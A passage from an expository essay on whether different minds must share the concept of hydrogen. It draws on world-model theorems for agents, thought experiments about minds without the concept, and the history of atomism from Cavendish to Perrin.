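Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to such worlds. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to act at random and to see only clues to the true state. One can still reconstruct the environment if the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible. Below that level, the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing about the environment.

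This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. The agent only needs to know which outcome is more likely, because once it has pressed a button, it has unlimited time and can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks the same, an agent with such goals needs to know nothing about the underlying states. The extension therefore has the same gap, because whoever sets the goal "fill the flask with hydrogen" has already supplied the concept.

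*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to filling that gap. Its agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and only has to do well on average. The bets don't generally reveal the world's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observations. But the agent must remember whatever distinctions it needs to bet well.

Suppose two flasks look equally empty. The agent saw someone fill one with the gas that zinc gives off in acid (hydrogen) and the other with air. When someone holds a match to the opening, the first flask pops 95 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the flasks, it must bet the same way on whether each will pop. It will then win 50 percent of its bets on average instead of 95 percent, or about 47 percent fewer. A competent agent must therefore remember a difference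 it can't see, which is much closer to positing a latent variable.

Nayebi also proved an agreement theorem. If two agents face the same bets, do almost as well as possible, and remember no more distinctions than they need, their memory states correspond one to one. Unlike the theorems about natural latents and condensation, this one derives agreement from performance on shared tasks.

This agreement covers only the distinctions that the agents' tasks test. Methane also burns, so agents tested only with matches might put hydrogen and methane in the same category. Testing the combustion products for carbon dioxide would force them to separate the two, since burning methane produces it and burning pure hydrogen doesn't. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

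The memory states that the agents share are also complete states, which need not have parts. An agent that had to remember whether each of ten flasks contained hydrogen or air would need 2^10, or 1,024, states. It could label each state arbitrarily, so that the labels for the states in which the third flask contains hydrogen had nothing in common. Nayebi's further result, about tasks that fall into separate blocks, requires only that the memory preserve the distinctions each block tests, which a single undivided memory could do.

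### How limited memory favours a new variable

Limits on memory give an agent a reason to divide its knowledge into reusable parts. Suppose it has 200 flasks, each containing one of four gases, and can perform 20 yes-or-no tests on each flask. The results depend only on the gas. To predict every result correctly, the agent could store them all separately, which would take 200 × 20 = 4,000 bits. Or it could store the 20 results for each gas once (4 × 20 = 80 bits) and a two-bit label for each flask (200 × 2 = 400 bits), for a total of 480 bits, not counting the rule for looking up the answers.

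The label is a new latent variable, since it is not in the list of tests. It adds 80 bits and saves 18 bits per flask, so it gives a net saving from the fifth flask on. If two of the tests are enough to tell the four gases apart, the agent can also perform those two on a new flask and predict the other 18 results.

This is why the variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a world as containing many environments, such as homes, restaurants and offices, that share a structure but differ in detail. An agent that moves among such places can reuse what it learned in one, and a variable for the kind of gas would be useful wherever gases behave the same way. An agent with only four flasks would do better to memorise the results, and one with almost unlimited memory would have little reason to look for a shorter description.

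## Minds that would never use the concept of hydrogen

A concept that isn't worth having today may become worth having later, when a mind takes on new tasks or gains more memory. Permanent uselessness is a stricter condition. Compare two versions of the same mind, one with the concept of hydrogen and one without it. The concept is permanently useless to that mind if, for every task it will ever face,

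performance without the concept ≥ performance with it, and

cost without the concept ≤ cost with it

The concept has some use if it improves even one task, or reduces the resources the task requires, such as memory, computing time and the effort of gathering data. It may still not be useful enough to justify the resources it requires itself.

"Every task" includes tasks that nobody has foreseen, so a mind can meet the condition without anyone knowing. The version of the mind without the concept may reorganise the rest of its model, but it can't keep the same grouping under a different name. Otherwise a mind could delete "hydrogen", go on using "the gas that makes water when it burns", and count as having lost the concept. For a mind that never had the concept, we imagine adding it and make the same comparison.

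A mind that would never use the concept of hydrogen isn't necessarily defective. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out, a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. There are at least six ways a mind might never use the concept, although some turn out not to work.

### No evidence of hydrogen

In *Science is indeed special*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Keaton (2017) imagines the "Shadow people", who are made of dark matter. They are as big as galaxies, and each of their blood cells is larger than a solar system. Their physics leaves out electrons, protons and neutrons, because they hardly interact with those particles.

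Hydrogen would still affect the Shadow people through its gravity. Ordinary matter makes up about a sixth of all matter, and it collapses into stars and thin discs, which dark matter doesn't do. The Shadow people could notice this and posit a second kind of matter, much as human astronomers posited dark matter. But they couldn't tell hydrogen from helium by gravity alone, because a ball of hydrogen and a ball of helium with the same mass and shape have exactly the same gravity.

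The spacing of galaxies offers one subtle clue. In the early universe, sound waves travelled through the hot gas until the nuclei captured electrons and became atoms. These waves made galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light years apart than a little nearer or farther. The Shadow people could measure this distance, but many theories about what the other matter is would fit that one number.

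They would therefore lack the concept of hydrogen, probably for good. A weak force between the two kinds of matter could change that. If dark particles sometimes bounced off nuclei, the recoil energy would depend on the nucleus's mass. A dark particle ten times as heavy as a proton could pass at most 33 percent of its energy to a proton, but up to 82 percent to a helium nucleus. These minds could use that difference to tell the two nuclei apart, though it wouldn't reveal hydrogen's electron.

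A mind could also live in a simulated world with different rules. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell of a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. A mind in this world would find the concept of a glider useful. The computer running the simulation contains some hydrogen, but that wouldn't matter to the mind if nothing from outside ever affected the grid.

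*Abstractions are not Natural* uses a similar example. A man from an isolated island who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, but this isn't evidence about whether the concept is natural. It would be evidence if he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still didn't have the concept. The mind in the Game of Life is like the man on the island. Its lack of the concept of hydrogen would be evidence only if it had a camera that showed it our world and at least one task that depended on what the camera showed.

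### No hydrogen atoms nearby

For about its first 380,000 years, the universe was too hot for hydrogen atoms to last. Three minutes after the Big Bang, the temperature was around a billion degrees, and a typical photon had thousands of times the energy needed to knock the electron out of a hydrogen atom. Even after 50,000 years, when the temperature had fallen to about 10,000 degrees, fewer than one proton in ten billion had an electron.

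A mind living then would have had protons and electrons all around it. It could have measured the attraction between them and calculated that they could form atoms, but it would have had little reason to. It would not have learned about atoms from distant light either, because free electrons scattered light before it could travel far, and everywhere else was just as hot.

The mind might never have needed the concept if all its tasks ended by year 50,000, but it would have needed it badly to plan for year 400,000. By then, the formation of atoms had made the universe transparent and changed how most ordinary matter behaved. So the mind lacks the concept only for now, and planning further ahead would be enough to make it useful.

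A neutron star is a more lasting example. It is the remains of a collapsed star, with more mass than the Sun in a ball about 24 kilometres across. The pressure in its crust is so great that electrons no longer belong to particular nuclei, so a mind living there would find no separate atoms. Starlight would not reach that mind either.

A mind on the surface could see the stars. The neutron star's gravity would shorten the wavelengths of incoming light by about a fifth, which would turn hydrogen's red line green, at about 531 nanometres. But the ratios between the wavelengths would not change, so the mind could still discover the pattern.

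The mind would have more trouble connecting the pattern to a substance. The magnetic field of a typical neutron star squeezes hydrogen atoms into narrow needles and greatly changes the wavelengths of their light. Light from a tube of glowing hydrogen on the surface would not match light from the stars, and the mind would have to work out the field's effect before it could tell that both contained the same substance.

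A mind on a neutron star would also have less reason than we do to care about hydrogen as a fuel. A gram of anything falling onto the star releases about 25 times as much energy as a gram of hydrogen fusing into helium. But many neutron stars pull gas from a companion star, and the hydrogen and helium build up on the surface until they explode. A mind that had to survive these explosions would want to know what the gas was made of.

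### Narrow and short-term goals

A chess program that only has to find good moves will never have the concept of hydrogen, because the concept would take up memory and never improve a move. If its goal were to go on winning games for the next thousand years, it would also have to keep a computer running, and might well need to know about fuels and batteries.

A thermostat can meet the condition even when hydrogen surrounds it. Many power stations cool their large generators with hydrogen, which carries heat away better than air and causes less drag. A thermostat in one of these generators only has to compare the temperature with a target and adjust a valve. If air leaked in and made the gas explosive, the thermostat would still control the temperature correctly. The concept of hydrogen would become useful if we gave the thermostat a gas sensor and judged it by whether the generator survived.

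A mind that cares only about the immediate future can still need the concept of hydrogen, whereas one that cares about only one thing may not. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, even agents that look only one step ahead have to know which action is best, and that can depend on hydrogen. Someone about to strike a match beside a flask needs to know whether it contains hydrogen or helium, even if they care only about the next second.

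Wentworth's conversation with Soto in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* includes the example of a mind that cares only about the tenth binary digit of one molecule's position. That mind can only guess the digit, so it would never use the concept of hydrogen or any other concept.

This holds only if the mind just has to predict the digit. Suppose it could act on the gas and wanted to make the digit a 1. It would need to hold the molecule still, and it might start by freezing the gas. Hydrogen freezes at about 14 degrees above absolute zero, but helium doesn't freeze at all at ordinary pressure, so the mind would have a reason to find out which gas it had.

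### Too little memory or time

According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a tarantula has no good concept of Bulgaria, and wouldn't acquire one even if it attended lectures on Bulgarian history and became president of Bulgaria. The tarantula doesn't meet the condition, because it would do its job as president better with a concept that its brain can't hold.

A slightly larger mind might be able to hold the concept of hydrogen but have better uses for the space. Suppose it has 2,000 bits of memory for concepts, filled by four concepts that each take 500 bits and save at least 5 bits a day. A concept of hydrogen would also take 500 bits but save only 3 bits a day. It would be useful, but the mind would have to drop a more useful concept to make room for it. With 500 more bits of memory, the mind could keep all five, and after 167 days hydrogen would have saved more bits than it takes to store.

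A mind can also die before it forms the concept of hydrogen. Cavendish described hydrogen gas almost 150 years before Niels Bohr explained the atom's spectrum in 1913, and nobody lives that long. If people had been unable to pass on what they learned, each of them would have had to start from nothing, and probably nobody would have got as far as the atom. Writing could help minds like these more than a bigger brain would.

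### Unlimited computing power

Some minds might be too powerful to need the concept of hydrogen. In modern physics, electrons and other particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space. A mind with enough computing power could calculate how the fields change without picking out any part of them as an atom. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes a similar point about an agent that learns classical physics first and quantum physics later. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum picture, so the agent's new model might not refer to them.

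Keaton's letter also describes tiny beings on "Planet Q" who see light one photon at a time and have brains that work like quantum computers. They have no use for the concept of an electromagnetic wave. Explaining one to them would be like telling ants on a painting made of dots that they were standing on a picture of an umbrella. But these beings can feel a single atom with their hands, so they would presumably have the concept of hydrogen. A mind that never used that concept would have to work at a level below atoms, where an atom is a larger pattern it has no need to notice.

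Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, produced something similar on a small scale. They used a row of cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Repeating the rule produces gliders, which are patterns that move and collide. They trained some networks to predict the row many steps later directly, and others to work through the steps in between. They then estimated, in bits, how much structure the best model contained for a given amount of computing.

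When computing was scarce, the networks that predicted the final row directly did better than those that worked step by step. They learned more structure as they got more computing, and Finzi and colleagues think they were learning about gliders and collisions. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the amount of structure learned fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule and were just applying it repeatedly. A mind that has enough computing to do this doesn't need the concept of gliders.

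Finzi and colleagues consider this situation unusual. They expect that with natural data and realistic amounts of computing, a network will usually find more structure when given more computing.

The networks in this experiment were also given the entire starting row, whereas no mind observes the entire state of a flask of gas. The researchers hid some of the 32 starting cells in another experiment, which used a different rule. The computation needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every possible starting row. Twenty hidden cells allow about a million starting rows. A flask of gas contains around 10^22 molecules, nearly all of them hidden.

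The usual reply to the objection is that every physical mind has to simplify. Suppose a computer simulates a water molecule with a million possible positions for each particle. Quantum mechanics assigns a number to every combination of positions. A water molecule has 10 electrons and 3 nuclei, so the computer must store (10^6)^13, or 10^78, numbers. Two water molecules would require 10^156 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

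A quantum computer could avoid this problem. It needs about 20 quantum bits for each particle, or 260 for the molecule, so the beings on Planet Q could model it. But the number of quantum bits still grows with the number of particles. A mind that is part of the universe is smaller than the universe, so it can't contain a complete model of everything, including itself, and has to leave things out or describe them more briefly.

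In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that observers like us find the laws of physics we do because we have limited computing power and think of ourselves as lasting through time. An observer that didn't blur the fine details together might never experience space as continuous. Wolfram's argument depends on his own theory that the universe is ultimately a computation, but the weaker claim that limited observers have to summarise what they observe does not.

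A mind with limited computing power doesn't strictly need the concept of atoms. If its computer were huge, it could simulate one small sealed box in full detail and ignore the rest of the world, but it would have very narrow goals. According to *Ontology Identification*, a realistic agent would have a map of the world with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering.

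### Could the simulator answer a question about hydrogen?

Suppose someone asks a mind with unlimited computing power how many hydrogen atoms are in a flask. Its simulation of the flask contains the answer, but only as the values of fields at an enormous number of points. To extract the answer, the mind needs a rule for counting the places where one electron is bound to one proton. That rule defines a hydrogen atom, so the mind must have the concept at least while it answers the question, even if nothing in its simulation uses it.

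The mind could get around this by simulating a chemist examining the flask and repeating whatever the chemist said. The concept of hydrogen would then be only in the simulated chemist. Since the chemist is part of the mind's model, it is hard to say whether the mind itself has the concept.

A mind that simulates the world as fields would still have to group parts of those fields, though hydrogen need not be one of the groups. To compare its simulation with what it observes, it must know which part of the fields corresponds to its camera, and to act, it must know which part corresponds to its arm.

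We might find it very hard to tell from outside which concepts such a mind had. *Ontology Identification* explains that there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program that predicts an agent's observations well. The program might contain a detailed model of the world in a format that nobody could read.

A mind that can compute without using any resources meets the condition, since it can work out the grouping whenever it needs it and then discard it. It still has the concept in another form, because it can always reconstruct it. If computing uses any resources at all, a mind that faces enough questions about hydrogen atoms will save resources by keeping the rule for finding them.

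### Designs that forbid the concept

Designers might limit which concepts a mind can form. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests restricting an artificial system to the concepts of fundamental physics, to make it harder for the system to model and manipulate people. Designers could try to exclude the concept of hydrogen in the same way.

An effective ban would be difficult. A mind that still had the concepts of water and oxygen could refer to "whatever is left of water when you take away the oxygen", so the designers would have to ban every combination of concepts that picked out hydrogen. By the theorem about natural latents, any variable that fully explains why two reliable instruments agree about the gas in a flask must determine which gas it is. So if the ban worked, the mind could no longer explain the agreement, and its predictions would get worse. It would then lack the concept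 without meeting the condition, because lifting the ban would help it. This fits de Blanc's remark that an agent with a fixed set of concepts is not a very powerful agent.

An agent with unlimited computing power might get around the ban by supposing that what it sees is simulated. *Ontology Identification* imagines such an agent, which can only consider the atomic physics of 1900. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, the agent would conclude that an enormous computer, built from 1900-style atoms, was simulating quantum physics and controlling what it saw, because that would be the simplest explanation still open to it.

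Protons and electrons would then reappear in the agent's model as data in the giant computer's memory. The agent could predict how hydrogen behaves, but it would think of hydrogen as software. If its goal were to make as much diamond as possible, it would ignore the carbon around it and try to influence the universe outside the computer, where it believed the real atoms were. So this agent has the concept of hydrogen in another, less convenient form. Its model would be much simpler if its designers let it consider atoms with parts.

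### The debate over "Abstractions are not Natural"

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a general argument from cases like these. It challenges readers to name an abstraction that no change to a mind's senses, limits or goals could remove, and concludes that we can expect two minds to share abstractions only if their senses, limits, goals and surroundings are all similar. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then be close to what the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that identical minds will use the same abstractions.

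In the comments, Wentworth agrees that the minds need to be in mostly the same environment, but argues that minds that achieve general capability don't need to meet the other conditions. For weaker minds, the hypothesis still predicts a discrete set of possible abstractions. Researchers could refute this by finding minds whose abstractions blend into one another without gaps.

A mind that avoids natural abstractions can simulate everything in detail. According to Wentworth, it can instead use abstractions that don't match the world, and make mistakes. For example, it might treat hydrogen and helium as a single light gas and fill its airships with whichever was cheaper, even though hydrogen is flammable.

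Another commenter disputes how much the senses matter, because people who are both deaf and blind can use the same abstractions as everyone else. Some follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and Helen Keller learned to speak without being able to see or hear. These cases show that concepts can survive a drastic change in the senses. They are weaker evidence about whether a mind would find those concepts unaided, because Keller learned from people who already had them.

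The post illustrates different goals with the dance that honeybees use to tell each other how far away flowers are. People don't naturally form the bees' concepts, and needed years of study to understand the dance. A commenter replies that the exact distance at which bees change their dance may be peculiar to bees, just as the metre is peculiar to some human cultures. But yards, cubits and metres are all units of distance, and distance itself is a natural abstraction. By the same reasoning, two minds could disagree about how to measure or subdivide hydrogen and still share the concept.

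Some commenters offer examples of natural abstractions, such as the counting numbers or atoms. These may well be natural, but they don't meet the author's challenge to name a concept that every mind uses, because a thermostat uses neither. Even if every concept is missing from some mind, a wide variety of minds could still share many concepts.

To settle how wide that variety is, someone would have to measure how much a mind must change before it loses a concept. According to the post, the researcher Alex Altair suggested that small changes to a mind's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes to its abstractions might require exponentially different goals. The post's author, who discussed the idea with Altair, knew of no work on this.

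Many of the minds in this section would need the concept of hydrogen after one modest change, such as a camera, a longer plan or a companion star. This is rough evidence that it is hard for a mind to remain without a use for hydrogen as everything else about it changes. But nobody has a scale for comparing these changes, and adding a new force of nature for the Shadow people is not a modest one.

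### Which of these minds could be generally capable?

If we count only minds that are competent at many tasks, we exclude the chess program, the thermostat, the mind that guesses digits and the tarantula. A mind whose designers had succeeded in banning the concept of hydrogen would be competent only at tasks where hydrogen made no difference.

Not all capable minds would have the concept of hydrogen. The Shadow people, or a mind in the Game of Life, would have no evidence of it and could never need the concept, however intelligent they were. Minds in the early universe or on the surface of a neutron star could also be very capable, but they would probably work out the atom once they made long plans or studied the stars.

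A capable artificial mind in our own world might still have concepts we couldn't understand. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers an extreme version in which a human concept, translated into a system's own terms, would be too large to fit in the system. Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, is right to expect AI systems to have fundamentally alien concepts.

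Even Yudkowsky makes an exception for much of physics. In a reply to the post, he expects some agreement between minds about the parts of nature that they only have to predict, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. If a mind has the concepts of electrons and protons, "hydrogen atom" can be translated for it in about a sentence. Another commenter points out that a mind that shared none of our concepts couldn't learn anything from our science books. It would have to repeat all the experiments, which would take a long time however intelligent it was.

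The most realistic exception is a capable mind with a gap in what it has learned. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no limited agent can have an accurate model of everything, because there are far more possible long-term goals than it could ever practise. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, a rate at which a quantity can go from 256 to 18 billion billion in three steps. An agent can therefore do well at a wide range of tasks and fail at others, and nobody may notice until a long plan depends on something it never learned.

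A machine that mines metal on a dry asteroid, repairs itself and runs on sunlight might never need the concept of hydrogen. It would have evidence of hydrogen, since sunlight contains hydrogen's dark lines and the solar wind, which is mostly protons, would strike its panels. But it could treat the Sun as a constant source of light, and this would work if the machine wore out after a million years. To plan for ten billion years, it would need to know that the Sun shines by fusing hydrogen, and that the hydrogen in the Sun's core will run out in about five billion years.

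## Whether another science could do without atoms

The mining machine on the asteroid doesn't need the concept of hydrogen because it never investigates how the Sun works. A stronger counterexample would be a civilisation that studied matter as thoroughly as people have and predicted its behaviour equally well, but never described it as made of atoms.

### Inevitability and contingency

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether every successful investigation of a subject would contain or imply the same correct results. *Inevitabilists* hold that any successful physics would match ours in content, while *contingentists* hold that a physics with different content could be just as successful. Hacking deliberately left the question open.

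The physicist Steven Weinberg (1996), in *Sokal's Hoax*, gave an inevitabilist answer. He compared the laws of physics to rocks in a field, which exist whatever words people invent for them. He concluded that if we ever translated the scientific works of creatures on a distant planet, we would find that they had discovered the same laws. But Weinberg also granted that hardly any known law is exactly true everywhere. Maxwell's equations, for example, hold only for weak and slowly varying electric and magnetic fields. A mind that lived in other conditions might have little use for the same approximations.

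The best-known contingentist is Andrew Pickering, a former physicist who studies the history of science. According to *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin, 2013), Pickering holds that physicists adjust their theories and instruments until the two fit, and that they could have reached an equally good fit without quarks, the particles that make up protons. Even if he is right, a physics without quarks could still include protons, and therefore hydrogen atoms.

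Pickering does think that some results would be the same for everyone. His example, in *Science, Contingency and Ontology* (2009), is a recipe for mauve dye that William Perkin patented in 1856. Any being that mixed the right chemicals and left them for 10 to 12 hours would get a black sludge containing the dye. But a being would be unlikely to find the recipe unless it had those chemicals and wanted a dye. Pickering believes that there are indefinitely many such reliable results, and that the ones a science settles on depend on its history.

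Hydrogen gas is simpler to make, by putting zinc in acid. A civilisation that never tried this could also get the gas by passing an electric current through water, or by passing steam over hot iron. It would fail to discover hydrogen only if it missed all of these methods or took no interest in the gas they produced.

Hacking's compromise, as Martin describes it, is that history determines which questions scientists ask, but the answers are then more or less inevitable. Scientists don't have to ask how heavy hydrogen gas is, but anyone who measures it will find it about 14 times lighter than air. Hacking also warned that inevitabilists can make their claim trivial. If aliens count as successful only when they ask our questions with our instruments and assumptions, of course they will get our answers.

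Contingentists have a demanding task too. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* sets three conditions for an interesting alternative to our science. The alternative must concern the same subject, reach a different but equally successful stable state, and disagree with ours about something fundamental. Nobody has produced a complete alternative to atomic physics. Contingentists can fairly reply that no philosopher could produce one alone, since atomic physics took thousands of scientists several centuries.

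Some existing alternative theories still include hydrogen. Martin discusses James Cushing's argument that physicists could have chosen David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics over Niels Bohr's. In Bohm's version, an electron has a definite position even when nobody measures it, but both versions predict the same spectrum for hydrogen atoms.

### Aliens with other aims

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, argues that science always comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it. Aliens would share our universe, but their bodies, surroundings and societies could give them different questions, methods and concepts. Mole-like creatures might never develop optics. Jellyfish-like creatures in a sea with few solid objects might compare amounts without ever counting. Rescher thinks we could not understand such a science now, just as we could not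 understand the human science of the remote future.

The moles could still discover hydrogen through chemistry. The jellyfish are a harder case, because atoms are things we count. Without whole numbers, the jellyfish could not notice that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen. But a science without optics or counting would predict less than ours does, so these examples show only that an alien science could be narrower. They don't show that it could succeed equally well without atoms.

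The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner take up similar questions in their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025). Johnston's review, *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (2025), describes how they extend the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we could communicate with. They multiply its estimate by the probabilities that a civilisation does science, that we could communicate with it, that its questions would mean something to us, and that we would benefit from the answers. If each probability were one half, one civilisation in 16 would meet all four conditions.

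The first condition may fail even for a civilisation with advanced technology. People made bread, beer and good swords for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. Whiteson and Warner suggest in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* that aliens might even learn to travel between stars this way. They think the important question is whether aliens want to understand the universe. Aliens who didn't might fill balloons with hydrogen, and so have a separate variable for the gas, but never wonder what it was made of.

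Whiteson told the physicist Sean Carroll, who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, that the book is an exercise in checking for bias and doesn't argue for Whiteson's own view. Whiteson also wondered whether people describe matter as tiny balls because they live on a planet with rocks. Carroll replied that only very specific ways of summarising microscopic detail produce equations that work, and expected aliens to discover our equations for fluid flow. But those equations treat a fluid as continuous, so aliens could have them without the concept of an atom.

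Many chemists resisted the idea of atoms for most of the nineteenth century, after a long dispute about what hydrogen was. We would not expect this if living among rocks made atoms seem natural.

### From inflammable air to hydrogen

In 1766, Cavendish described hydrogen gas, which he had made by dissolving metals in acid and called "inflammable air". A given weight of zinc produced the same amount of gas in either of two acids, so he concluded that the gas came from the metal. Chemists at the time believed that metals and fuels contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped when they burned. Cavendish thought that inflammable air was the metal's phlogiston.

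In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in inflammable air, and the gas disappeared while the oxide turned into lead. Chemists thought of the oxide as lead without its phlogiston, so this looked like proof that the gas was phlogiston. According to modern chemistry, the gas was hydrogen, and it combined with oxygen from the oxide to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he was unlikely to notice a few extra drops.

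Cavendish then burned inflammable air in what we call oxygen and got pure water. He thought inflammable air was probably water combined with phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier concluded instead that water was a compound and that inflammable air was one of its two elements. In 1787 he and his colleagues named this element hydrogen, from the Greek for "water-former".

The two sides could agree on which flasks contained inflammable air, and that it was very light and burned. They therefore shared the concept of the gas, but only Lavoisier had the concept of the element hydrogen. Cavendish grouped the gas with zinc because he thought both were rich in phlogiston, while Lavoisier grouped it with water because both contained hydrogen.

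The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists abandoned phlogiston too soon. Phlogiston explained why metals resemble one another, which Lavoisier's theory did not. Lavoisier also made mistakes, such as believing that all acids contain oxygen. Chang suggests that if chemists had kept both systems, they might have reached ideas like chemical energy and the electron sooner.

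The reaction of zinc with acid makes this suggestion plausible. Each zinc atom gives up two electrons, and two hydrogen ions from the acid take one each. So something from the metal does end up in the gas, as Cavendish thought. But a chemist who developed his theory in this direction would also need a name for what the electrons joined, which we call hydrogen ions. A better phlogiston theory might therefore have led to hydrogen by a different route. This is speculative, because nobody developed such a theory, and by the 1780s phlogiston's supporters disagreed about what it was.

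### Chemistry by combining weights

In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each element consists of identical atoms with a characteristic weight. This explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, but it didn't settle what the atoms weighed. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a particle of water had one atom of each, as Dalton wrongly assumed for simplicity, an oxygen atom would weigh about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. It actually has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so an oxygen atom weighs about 16 times as much.

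Jöns Jakob Berzelius pointed out that chemists could use formulae without believing in atoms. "H₂O" could mean that water contains two standard weights of hydrogen for each one of oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, no chemical test of the time could distinguish this reading from Dalton's atomic one.

Chemists learned a lot about hydrogen this way. The simplest formula for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CH₂O. But chlorine can replace the hydrogen one quarter at a time. Replacing one, two or three quarters produces three similar acids, while replacing the remaining quarter produces a compound that isn't an acid. Chemists therefore doubled the formula to C₂H₄O₂ and wrote one hydrogen apart from the other three. A chemist who rejected atoms still had to say that the hydrogen came in four portions, and that one differed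 from the rest.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, used this history to argue that chemistry did not support atomism. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald agreed that formulae didn't require atoms, and preferred thermodynamics, the study of heat and energy. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that science should describe experience as economically as possible. He is said to have asked people who believed in atoms, "Have you seen one?", though he considered atoms a useful device for organising observations.

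These were reasonable objections. Thermodynamics could predict which way a reaction would go, which Dalton's theory could not. The kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, gave wrong values for the heat needed to warm some gases. For several decades, scientists who rejected atoms did successful work on the same subject as those who accepted them. This is probably the closest humans have come to a science of matter without atoms. But it was only partly a rival to atomic theory, because Ostwald and Duhem mostly declined to say what physical structure the formulae represented.

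### Perrin weighs the atom

The physicist Jean Perrin changed most of the remaining sceptics' minds. From 1908 he studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. According to the kinetic theory, molecules of the liquid keep striking the grains, and the grains have the same average energy of motion as the molecules of a gas at the same temperature. Grains in water should therefore thin out with height, as air does, but over a far shorter distance because they are much heavier than air molecules.

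In one series, Perrin counted grains of a yellow resin at four heights, each 0.03 millimetres above the last. Their relative numbers were 100, 47, 23 and 12, so the number roughly halved at each step. The density of hydrogen gas at room temperature would halve over a height of about 85 kilometres. One can calculate this height from the gas's pressure and density, without assuming that the gas consists of molecules.

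Since 85 kilometres is nearly three billion times 0.03 millimetres, each grain must have weighed nearly three billion times as much as a hydrogen molecule. Each grain's weight, minus that of the water it displaced, was about 8 × 10^(−15) grams. A hydrogen molecule has two atoms, so each atom weighs about 1.4 × 10^(−24) grams. The modern figure is 1.67 × 10^(−24) grams.

Perrin expressed his results as estimates of Avogadro's number, which is roughly the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen. The grains could have given almost any answer. If they had spread out evenly, the estimate would have been zero, and if they had all sunk to the bottom, it would have been infinite. Perrin's best estimate by this method was 6.82 × 10^23. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he eventually listed 13 methods that gave similar results. They included these:

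| Method | Estimate of Avogadro's number |
|---|---|
| Heights of grains in water | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 × 10^23 |

The modern value is 6.02 × 10^23, so the last estimate is about 25 percent too high. Even so, the agreement is remarkably close for such different methods.

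Atoms explain why a ratio involving heat matches one involving electricity. The first is the gas constant, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a standard quantity of gas, divided by Boltzmann's constant, which sets the strength of random heat motion. The second is the electric charge needed to release a gram of hydrogen from water, about 96,500 coulombs, divided by the charge of one electron. Both ratios equal 6.02 × 10^23 because both are counts of the same units. A sceptic could try to explain some of the agreement without atoms. Perhaps matter is continuous, and Brownian motion and the radiation from hot bodies both reveal Boltzmann's constant because it is a property of that continuous matter. But then there would be no reason for the heat ratio to match the electrical one.

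Brownian motion also exposed a fault in thermodynamics. A grain that drifts upwards gains energy, which it takes from the heat of the water. The second law of thermodynamics, read strictly, forbids this, but the kinetic theory allows it as a chance fluctuation. The science without atoms was therefore no longer as successful as the kinetic theory. Ostwald accepted atoms, and one reason he gave was that Perrin's calculation needed only the most basic assumptions of the kinetic theory. Mach and Duhem still did not accept them, and in 1910 Mach wrote that if physicists had to believe in atoms, he would rather not be counted as a physicist.

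### When two theories share a concept

A successful alien theory might contain the concept of an atom without using the word "atom". We can compare theories, as we can compare minds, by what their terms refer to and by the inferences they support.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word for a substance refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people apply it to. Speakers can therefore refer to a substance even if they are badly wrong about its nature. On this view, Cavendish was talking about hydrogen when he talked about the gas from zinc, even though he thought it was phlogiston.

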